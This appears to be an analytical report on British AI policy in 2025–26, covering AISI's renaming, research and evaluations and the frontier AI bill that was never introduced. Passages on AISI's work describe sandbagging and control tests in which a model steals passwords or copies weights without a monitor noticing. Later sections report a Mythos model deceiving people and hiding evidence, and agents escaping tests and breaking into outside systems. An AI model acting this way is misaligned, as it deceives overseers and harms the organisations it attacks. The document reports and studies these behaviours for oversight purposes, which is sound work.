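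The launch list has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. They include Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada, Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, but no British, American or Chinese leader. The call remained open to others, so the list shows only who supported it on the first day. When Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security three weeks later, the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) noted that Carney had signed the call. For Britain, it cited Prime Minister Andy Burnham's promise to make AI central to the country's G20 presidency in 2027.

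Britain's 2025 objections do not apply well to this call, which addresses security directly and makes clearer proposals on testing, incident reports and an international institution than anything in the Paris statement. The call still leaves most of the difficult decisions for later. It is not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that it neither creates a UN agency nor specifies the thresholds at which governments would act. Even the "mandatory" testing would need national laws or a treaty. Britain had no such law, so it would have been asking companies for testing that it did not itself require.

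Staying off the list did not necessarily mean siding with the United States. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that France, Italy and Poland were also missing. Only eight of the EU's 27 member states had a leader on the launch list, although the Commission's president had signed. Støre wanted the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency to take a larger role, so he evidently still saw Britain as a possible partner.

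Seven weeks later Macron produced a declaration of his own. On 9 November 2026 he chaired a largely virtual meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signatories to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also promise to publish non-sensitive evaluation results and share warnings about serious incidents, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Developers are to disclose their models' known risks and create ways to shut the models down when necessary.

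Six countries signed the declaration: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google and Meta did not sign. The French campaign group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. The signatories set no shared limits on risk.

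Burnham took part in the meeting and thanked Macron for his work on international cooperation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), but Britain was not among the six signatories. Japan, Sierra Leone and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part without signing. Arab48 found no official EU representative among the participants, and the EU did not sign either, so on this occasion Britain's position matched that of both the US and the EU.

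Neither Britain nor the United States signed the Paris statement or was among the initial signatories of the two later declarations. Three cases are too few to show that Britain had a policy of refusing such texts or of following the American lead, particularly as EU members were divided over both declarations in 2026. But they do weaken the claim that Britain was waiting for a text that covered security more fully. The partnership with Canada suggests that the government preferred practical cooperation between testing institutes, since the two countries agreed to exchange information on frontier risks and explore joint evaluations.

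Burnham did not reject the aims of the declarations either. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Stubb and Støre had asked leaders to endorse much the same principle in September, but Burnham wanted governments to agree to it through the G20, under a British presidency.

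## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The institute, still abbreviated as AISI, continued to rely on voluntary access to models. Kyle's announcement placed no duty on developers, so it didn't change the legal gap with the EU. But in Britain, AISI does much of the work that the EU expects its law to make companies do, so a change in what AISI studies would matter.

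### What Kyle announced

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ties the new name to serious risks with security implications. Its examples are chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. According to the release, AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and study, among other things, how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. AISI would also assess frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, and draw on the National Cyber Security Centre.

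Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology, and made two points that the press release had left out. He said he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that Britain must not ignore this.

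The government announced the new name and an agreement with the American developer Anthropic on the same day. A government unit for "sovereign AI" had negotiated the agreement, under which the two sides would explore how AI could improve public services and scientific research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that British agencies would use its assistant, Claude. Meyer (2025) reported in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the government would also use Anthropic's data on how people use Claude at work to plan for workforce changes. The announcement mentioned no payment, and ministers said they wanted similar agreements with other companies.

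The agreement meant that the government wanted Anthropic's help with public services while also relying on AISI to find faults in the company's models. Amodei said Anthropic would keep working with AISI on evaluations, but AISI had no legal right to that cooperation.

### Retreat or relabelling

Meyer saw the change as a retreat. He wrote that AISI was no longer watching for harms to society, that it no longer seemed to focus on AI escaping human control, and that Britain appeared to be falling into lockstep with President Trump. The timing supported this view, since Britain and the United States had just declined to sign the Paris declaration and Vice President Vance had told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

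Kyle said in the press release that AISI's work "won't change". Hogarth, AISI's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had.

Parts of the announcement appear to be written for an American audience. The promise that the institute would not focus on freedom of speech conceded nothing, because AISI's founding document did not give it the job of policing speech. But the promise addressed a complaint Vance had made in Paris about governments deciding which opinions count as misinformation. British ministers may have anticipated American preferences, but they were not copying an American name, since the US Department of Commerce did not rename its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)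 until June 2025.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group that is often critical of the industry, had a different objection. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw the link with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier models for defence and national security. She argued that such models are themselves a security risk, because they are vulnerable to cyberattack and an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed the possibility that AISI would investigate this, but feared that the models would be declared fit for military use too early, after superficial checks. She wanted evaluators kept separate from partnerships with industry.

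Kyle's letter describes a narrower role for the defence laboratory, helping to assess whether advanced AI could assist with dangerous science. That is a study of threats, and AISI has not published any approval of a model for military use. Khlaaf's concern about independence is harder to dismiss, given the agreement with Anthropic. Outsiders also cannot check all of AISI's work, because it does not publish its full methods and left the details of its chemistry and biology research out of its public agenda.

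### The research agenda before and after

AISI's later research is better evidence than the speeches. Its 2023 founding document named four areas for evaluation. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) dates the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* to 6 May 2025, less than three months after the announcement in Munich.

| Area in 2023 | Closest work in the May 2025 agenda |
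|---|---|
| Capabilities that help malicious users | Cyber misuse, dual-use science and a new strand on criminal misuse |
| Effects on society, such as manipulation or discrimination | Human influence and societal resilience, but no work on discrimination |
| Strength of safeguards | Attacks on safeguards and research into better ones |
| Loss of human control | Autonomous systems, control and alignment |

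Three of the four areas stayed the same or grew. The one on society changed most, although AISI kept it, contrary to Meyer's expectation. Its researchers still study whether AI can manipulate people, including through the emotional bonds that users form with chatbots. In one experiment, a detective questions another player over chat to work out that player's gender, and the player may lie. Either role can be filled by a person or a chatbot, so researchers can compare how well people and chatbots deceive and detect deception. AISI later published a large study of AI persuasion in the journal Science.

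The work on societal resilience was new in 2025. It covers problems that arise when many people and businesses rely on AI at once, such as disruption to jobs or instability in markets where AI agents trade with one another.

Bias did disappear from the agenda. Kyle told Onwurah that his department was dealing with it through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The first supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI, and the second involves checking that organisations use AI safely and responsibly. He did not say that either involved testing frontier models for discrimination, which AISI's founding document had included. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms.

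It became less clear in July 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham abolished the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns online safety, misinformation and AI strategy to other departments but does not mention bias in AI. The applicant in the government's recruitment example could not expect AISI to have tested the underlying model for the bias that led to her rejection.

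### Work on loss of control

The agenda contradicts Meyer's suggestion that AISI had lost interest in AI escaping human control. He wrote on the day of the announcement, and the press release had not mentioned the subject.

One team tests whether models have the abilities they would need to evade control. It breaks a feared outcome into smaller steps and writes tests for each. The team built 50 tasks to find out whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to copy out another model's parameters while doing a legitimate job, without a monitoring model noticing.

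Such tests are useful only if the model shows what it can do. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model hides its abilities or bad behaviour during testing. A model might recognise the test and deliberately do badly, or behave well until a date by which testing has probably ended. It might also misbehave too rarely for a test to catch. A model that misbehaves once in 1,000 runs has about a 90 per cent chance of passing a 100-run test (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). AISI is therefore studying ways to detect deception from a model's written reasoning and internal activity.

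In a second line of research, known as control, researchers assume that a model may be working against its operators and look for restrictions and monitoring that would stop it from doing damage. AISI built a test environment, ControlArena, that imitates the computer systems of a leading developer. Researchers give a model an ordinary programming task along with a hidden harmful one, such as stealing passwords or sabotaging safety research, and measure whether the safeguards catch it.

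AISI has also sketched how a company might argue that a model it uses internally will not leak sensitive data. The argument holds only if testers have drawn out the model's full ability to steal data, the safeguards work as well in use as they did in testing, and the company makes cautious predictions from the results.

Alignment research aims to make models that don't try to cause harm. AISI's team began with honesty, partly because an honest system could help with other safety research. One method it studies is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges, in the hope that exposing a lie is easier than sustaining one. However, a dishonest debater can quickly build an argument so convoluted that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it.

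The team wants what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have a property such as honesty if its training converges on a stable solution. Such a proof does not show that a real model's training will converge. The team does not claim to be close to a solution. In a post about the agenda, the AI Security Institute wrote that no known technical method is reliable for systems beyond human-level general intelligence. By February 2026, its Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, had selected 60 projects and raised £27 million with its partners.

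Few governments would fund this kind of theory if they wanted only to catch criminals and protect computer networks, and AISI still described its field as "AI safety and security" after it changed its name. Kyle's account of the technical work was therefore more accurate than Meyer's, though Meyer was right about bias.

### The Mythos evaluations

AISI's best-known work under its new name is its testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared people would use it to find and exploit security flaws. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, and it published its results six days after the announcement.

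The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In one, called "capture the flag", a model has to break into a target and retrieve hidden text. The Institute ran these tests several times at each level of difficulty, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert level. No model had completed a task at that level before April 2025.

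Those exercises test separate skills, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

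Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the failure showed little about whether it could attack the industrial ones.

In May AISI tested a newer version of the model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent, and chance alone could produce the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. The results do show that the model could complete both attacks.

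AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once it had access to the network. The tests did not show that it could break into a well-defended company. The simulated networks had no staff defending them and lacked common defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI had also given it network access and told it to attack. AISI planned harder tests with active defences.

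In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities, measured by the length of task that models can complete, were doubling every eight months. It cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026, and by May Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The February revision raised the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to almost six times. AISI did not know whether the latest jump would last.

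Later tests combined the work on cyberattacks and loss of control. In August 2026, Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* described an exercise in which a Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour. AISI said it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

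AISI also followed Kyle's instruction to test models from anywhere. In 2026 it found that the cyber capabilities of the Chinese open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so a shorter gap gives defenders less time to prepare.

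### Money, staff and legal status

AISI has far more money than its American counterpart, CAISI. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts AISI's budget at about £66 million a year and says it received £240 million from the government in 2025. The £240 million was probably meant to cover several years, since it is more than three and a half times the annual budget. The Indian Express gives £360 million as AISI's total government backing, which may include earlier grants. Both put CAISI's funding at about $10 million a year, roughly a ninth of AISI's annual budget.

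The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran AISI until July 2026. In its last annual report, DSIT (2026) wrote that by March 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers.

When Burnham abolished that department on 22 July 2026, responsibility for AISI passed to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. AISI's website still listed it under the old department at the end of November. The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister, but Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

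AISI also changed its leaders that autumn. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, left that full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By 30 November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell.

Neither the new name nor the new department changed AISI's legal position. It remains a research organisation, not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation could let AISI compel a company to share a model.

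### AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office

CAISI also relies on voluntary access, even after President Trump's order of June 2026, whereas the EU's AI Office has the law behind it.

| | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Cabinet Office | US Department of Commerce | European Commission |
| Main role | Testing and research | Testing and standards | Supervising providers under the AI Act |
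| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can demand it, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses |
| Power over a model's release | None | None | The Commission can restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn |

AISI cannot force companies to make changes, so its influence depends on developers wanting to fix what it finds, and often they do. The Indian Express reports that AISI's testers got past the safeguards on a new ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The testers share such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

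On paper, the EU's AI Office could compel developers to let it test their models, but it has no public record of testing comparable to AISI's. AISI was able to test Mythos Preview because Anthropic agreed. The AI Office's powers might not have secured the same access in April, even if they had already been in force, because the EU's duties cover only models on the European market and Anthropic was withholding this one from general release.

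Such an agreement can also lapse for reasons unrelated to AISI or the developer. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and 17 days passed before access resumed.

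## The frontier AI bill that was promised and not introduced

If Parliament gave AISI a legal right to test developers' models, it would not need their agreement. Before it won the general election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised to regulate these companies. Over the next two years its ministers postponed the planned bill, enlarged it and then stopped promising it. By 4 December 2026 they had neither introduced a frontier AI bill nor published a draft. Outsiders know about its contents only from a few public remarks and from unnamed sources who spoke to newspapers.

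### From the manifesto to Burnham's government

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The same sentence promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament has since made creating them a crime, but it has not enacted the promised AI regulation.

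The government softened its wording within weeks. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, which opened the new Parliament, it said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. None of the bills it announced that day did so. According to The Stack's *King's Speech*, Conservatives complained of a "mystery bill" that would create months of uncertainty and cost jobs.

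Ministers at first wanted a short bill, and The Guardian later reported that they had hoped to publish it before Christmas 2024. On 6 November, the day after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that legislation would come within the next year. The bill had still not been published in February 2025, when Labour sources told The Guardian that it would not appear before the summer.

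By June, according to the Guardian, Kyle instead intended to wait until the next session of Parliament and introduce a "comprehensive" bill covering both AI safety and copyright. That meant a delay of at least another year, because the session that began in July 2024 was unusually long.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer replaced Kyle with Liz Kendall in September 2025. When an MP asked her on 10 September whether she would deliver an AI bill, she replied that it was "early days in this job" and that she would act wherever necessary, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Topical Questions*. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI*, a profile of her new AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, still mentioned a forthcoming bill. The bill had become uncertain by 19 January 2026, when Narayan (2026), asked about regulation, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government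 "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions".

Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that the next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained 37 bills and no plans for further regulation of AI. The closest measure was a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would let businesses test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. When an MP asked a week later what the government was doing to make sure companies developed AI responsibly, Narayan cited AISI, a British industry to check AI systems, and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*.

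Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. He dismissed Kendall and moved Narayan to the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026). Burnham's team had reportedly worried about Starmer's "unfettered tech boosterism", but AI seemed "largely peripheral" to the new prime minister, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*. Narayan's early priorities were chip manufacturing and drones. He hinted at legislation to stop foreign buyers from acquiring significant British AI companies, according to the law firm TLT (2026). A legal commentary published by Mondaq in September found no movement on a frontier AI bill under Burnham.

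### What the short bill was reported to contain

The official record of the bill's planned contents is brief. The King's Speech mentioned "requirements" on developers without naming any. At the Financial Times conference, Kyle added that the bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers, with more freedom to act in the public interest.

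The most specific detail comes from The Guardian's unnamed sources, who said companies would have had to hand over large models for AISI to test. This fits Kyle's description, and the two accounts together suggest a bill built around a single duty.

Under the reported British bill, the state would have tested models, and developers' main duty would have been to allow this. The AI Act instead requires developers to test their own models and has the AI Office check their work. The AI Office can also demand access to a model, but no rule requires it to test every new one. If the reports were accurate, the British bill would have been much narrower than the AI Act but stricter on state testing.

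Suppose a developer trains a model that can help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. In the EU, the developer itself has to look for that ability and reduce the risk. Under the British bill, AISI would have looked for it, which is safer if the developer is careless or has a reason not to find it. But the reports do not describe what would have happened once AISI found it. Unless the bill also let someone order changes or delay a release, AISI would still have had to persuade the developer to fix the problem.

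Neither Kyle nor the newspapers' sources said how the bill would define the most powerful models, whether companies would have to provide them before release, or what the penalty for refusing would be. They also did not explain how the bill would apply to a foreign company that had not yet put its model on sale in Britain. Those details would have determined whether the duty gave AISI much more than it already had.

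### Keeping in step with Washington

The main evidence that Britain delayed the bill to please Trump is a February 2025 report in The Guardian. Its sources said that his election had led to a rethink, and that ministers were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* reports that the Labour MP Chi Onwurah was also concerned that ministers had delayed the bill to please the Trump administration.

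The timing is consistent with American politics having influenced the delay. Ministers missed their Christmas target soon after Trump's election, Trump withdrew the American reporting requirement in January, and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration in February. The bill would also have applied mostly to American companies.

However, the sources disagreed about how far the bill had progressed. One told The Guardian that officials had prepared a version months earlier and that Trump had put it in doubt. Another said that there were still no firm proposals, in which case the bill might not have appeared by Christmas whoever won the US election. Kyle had also repeated the promise after he knew the result.

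A wish to please Washington does not explain the June 2025 plan well. A government that mainly wanted to avoid annoying American developers would be unlikely to add copyright to the bill, which those developers were already fighting over with British artists and publishers. Fear of American retaliation came up again in the 2026 debate over aligning with the EU AI Act, but no official document links it to the failure to introduce the bill.

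### The copyright dispute

Developers train models on huge amounts of text, images and music, much of it protected by copyright. In December 2024 the British government proposed to let them use such works unless the rights holder opted out. Writers, musicians and publishers objected that this put the burden on them, and that they could not enforce an opt-out without knowing which works a company had used.

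The dispute dominated debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mainly about other uses of data. Members of the House of Lords, led by Baroness Kidron, amended it to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they had used. The House of Commons removed the amendment, the Lords passed new versions, and the bill went back and forth until June 2025. The final Act left out the disclosure requirement but obliged ministers to report to Parliament on copyright and AI. Kendall published a progress update on 15 December 2025 (Kendall, 2025) and the full report on 18 March 2026, which she announced in *Copyright and AI Progress* (UK Parliament, 2026).

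Once Kyle had decided to put copyright into the AI bill, this timetable became an obstacle. The full report came out only eight weeks before the King's Speech and settled little. By then the government had dropped its opt-out proposal, which a minister later admitted neither the creative nor the technology industry had supported. The government's new position, quoted by Osborne Clarke, was that it "no longer has a preferred option", so ministers had no copyright policy to put in a comprehensive bill.

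The copyright dispute does not explain why ministers missed their first deadline, because the short bill did not deal with copyright. Nor does it explain why they kept frontier AI and copyright together. AISI can test a model without knowing who owns its training data, so ministers could have gone back to the short bill at any time. They passed other AI measures while copyright was unresolved. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, makes it a crime to make or supply AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse.

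### The growth agenda

Nine days after the 2024 King's Speech, the government announced work on a plan to use AI for economic growth (UK Parliament, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, 2024). Unlike the bill, the plan appeared within six months. Kyle presented it to MPs in January 2025, promising to "grow the economy, backing British business" (*Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*).

His successor, Liz Kendall, kept the emphasis. In her first speech on AI as technology secretary, on 28 January 2026, she said Britain was "in a race for the future" (Kendall, 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*). The May 2026 King's Speech is stronger evidence of the government's priorities than either speech, because parliamentary time is scarce. It included a bill that would relax rules for companies trying out AI, but no bill that would place duties on frontier developers.

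Narayan's evidence to MPs on 8 July 2026 helps explain why ministers might have been cautious (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). He said one of his first tasks as minister had been to negotiate for 100,000 of the specialised chips that AI systems run on, which Britain cannot yet make. He also said that "AI growth zones", where the government speeds up planning permission for data centres, had attracted more than £28 billion of private investment. Much of this depends on American companies, so a minister courting them had a reason not to regulate them at the same time.

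None of these statements describes the bill as an obstacle to growth, though, and Labour had promised the bill and growth together in July 2024. A duty on a handful of very large developers would have cost most British businesses nothing. Delay also harms companies, because they cannot plan for a law that ministers keep promising without describing. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy* listed regulatory uncertainty among the biggest drags on growth. The growth agenda probably made the bill a lower priority, but it did not give ministers a good reason to abandon it.

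### Confidence in voluntary access

Ministers have mostly given this explanation. When asked in October 2025 to assess the effect of compulsory pre-release testing, Narayan (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI already tested models in voluntary collaboration with developers. The following February, a committee asked him whether the government planned to put AISI on a statutory footing. He said its access was "unparalleled globally" and that he had seen no reason to think changing its design would improve it.

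AISI's record partly supported him, as its early access to Claude Mythos Preview showed two months later. But ministers had also been satisfied with voluntary testing when they were still promising a law. In November 2024 Kyle said the existing agreement was working and, in the same speech, that he wanted to make it binding. Satisfaction with the agreement therefore cannot explain why the government changed its mind.

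It also became harder to sustain. In July 2026 a Commons committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access to advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). In September AISI temporarily lost access to new American models. When access was restored, Narayan said that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A British statute might not have prevented the interruption, because the White House had reportedly asked for the models to be withheld.

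The most likely explanation is that the reason for the delay changed over time. Caution about Trump, and perhaps an unfinished draft, held up the short bill in the winter of 2024–25. Copyright then held up its larger replacement until March 2026. By May 2026 the government was committed to growth and content with voluntary access, and nothing forced it to return to the original plan. The explanation for the first delay relies on anonymous sources, and ministers have never confirmed any part of this account.

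### The government's case for waiting

Narayan set out the case most fully on 25 February 2026, in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He first noted that existing laws, including those on equality and data protection, already cover AI. Regulators enforce these laws after a product is in use, while AISI looks for dangers before release.

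He also argued that Parliament regulates better when it knows what harm it is trying to prevent. His example was the Online Safety Act, the main British law on harmful internet content. When ministers found that some AI chatbots might fall outside it, they sought powers to include them, which Parliament granted in the Crime and Policing Act. Narayan thought "static forms of regulation" suited AI badly, and a single law covering all of it might have taken longer and become outdated sooner.

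Critics reply that this method works only for harms that someone has noticed. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, warned that "wait and see" would inevitably become "whack-a-mole". The Conservative peer Lord Holmes, who has proposed his own AI bill, quoted her in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. He also argued that the government was contradicting itself by planning no AI bill despite having indicated that frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and its planned testing zones all needed primary legislation.

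The committee also exposed a weakness in the government's promise to fill gaps in the law, which depends on finding them first. Onwurah asked Narayan whether anyone had completed the review of gaps that MPs had requested in 2023. He replied that he had "not seen a single look" across AI as a whole. He was fairly confident about the gaps in his own department's field but could not speak for regulators elsewhere.

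Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could stop a company from deploying a dangerous system. He could name only the conditions that data law places on automated decisions about people. She compared AI with medicines, which need approval before sale. He thought AI was more like the internet, a general technology with too many uses for one approval to make sense.

Narayan's answer is a good argument against licensing every AI product, but the manifesto did not promise to do that. The government usually says that "the vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated where people use them. That allows for a few exceptions, and the previous government had already explained why frontier models should be among them. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, regulators should not rely on the first case to reveal a gap in the rules. Waiting is therefore much easier to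 justify for a broad AI act than for the short bill that Labour first had in mind.

Public opinion gives ministers no obvious reason to delay the bill. In YouGov polling cited by City AM, 95 per cent of respondents wanted a power to shut down unsafe AI, and 9 per cent trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. Respondents to such polls do not have to weigh the drawbacks, so the figures are better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular bill.

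### What ministers have said since August 2026

In early August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that Britain could introduce binding rules if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He said ministers cared about the result and were not committed to any one mechanism. Like the Conservative conditions of February 2024, his statement included no date or measurable trigger for binding rules. AISI lost access to new American models the following month, and the government did not announce a bill in response.

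By then, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and got into other organisations' computers. On 4 September, in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether he was considering statutory requirements.

Three days later, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* how the government was responding. He listed £115 million for work on AI and biological threats and for a team to deal with incidents involving AI agents. He also listed new official guidance on using agents securely and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill for essential services, but did not mention a frontier AI bill.

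Narayan argued that existing good practice "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". If so, the developers had failed to follow available advice, which is a reason to make some of it compulsory. AISI had a similar incident in its own testing, so expertise alone was not enough to prevent them. Narayan added that the affected organisations had all met the applicable cybersecurity standards. Yet the measures he listed would mostly strengthen potential victims and the state, and place few duties on the companies whose agents had escaped.

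The following day the government declined to support a backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. It was still "exploring" narrower action on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also argued that laws achieve little without institutions to enforce them, citing the factory inspectorate of 1833, which was created because earlier laws to protect children in mills had not worked. But those inspectors had a legal right to enter mills and a statute to enforce, while AISI has the expertise but neither of these.

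The government also said it would look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked.

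Burnham took a more urgent tone on 30 November, after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he suspected AI tools had made possible. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and international standards for governments to discuss. The Prime Minister's Office reported that he had asked developers to be transparent and had offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The only bill he promised to pass was the cybersecurity bill. It would cover data centres and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but Downing Street's description included no requirement for developers to submit models for testing.

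The next King's Speech is not due before late 2027, according to Mondaq. Ministers can introduce a bill without announcing it in a King's Speech, so they could legislate sooner, but by 4 December 2026 they had not committed to doing so.

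## What Parliament has proposed in place of the missing bill

Pressure on the government to legislate grew in the summer of 2026, after AI agents got into real computer systems without permission. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to conceal what they were doing, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Those models had not deliberately escaped, Mondaq (2026) reports, but had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Meta disclosed a similar incident. The head of a security company told Infosecurity Magazine that an OpenAI agent had also got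 into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that this took months to come to light.

No British law specifically required these companies to prevent such escapes or report them. MPs and peers have proposed remedies ranging from extra clauses in a cybersecurity bill to life imprisonment for people who build superintelligent AI. As of 4 December 2026, only the cybersecurity bill had government support, and most of its duties fall on organisations that an AI system might attack.

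### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Since 2018 Britain has required operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, water and health care, to protect their computer systems. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend these rules to data centres and more IT suppliers. It would also give organisations 24 hours to report a serious attack.

If an AI agent escaped from a developer's test and disrupted a hospital, the hospital would have to report the attack within a day, but the developer would have no matching duty to report the escape. The bill could cover a developer that ran a large data centre in Britain, but only as the data centre's operator.

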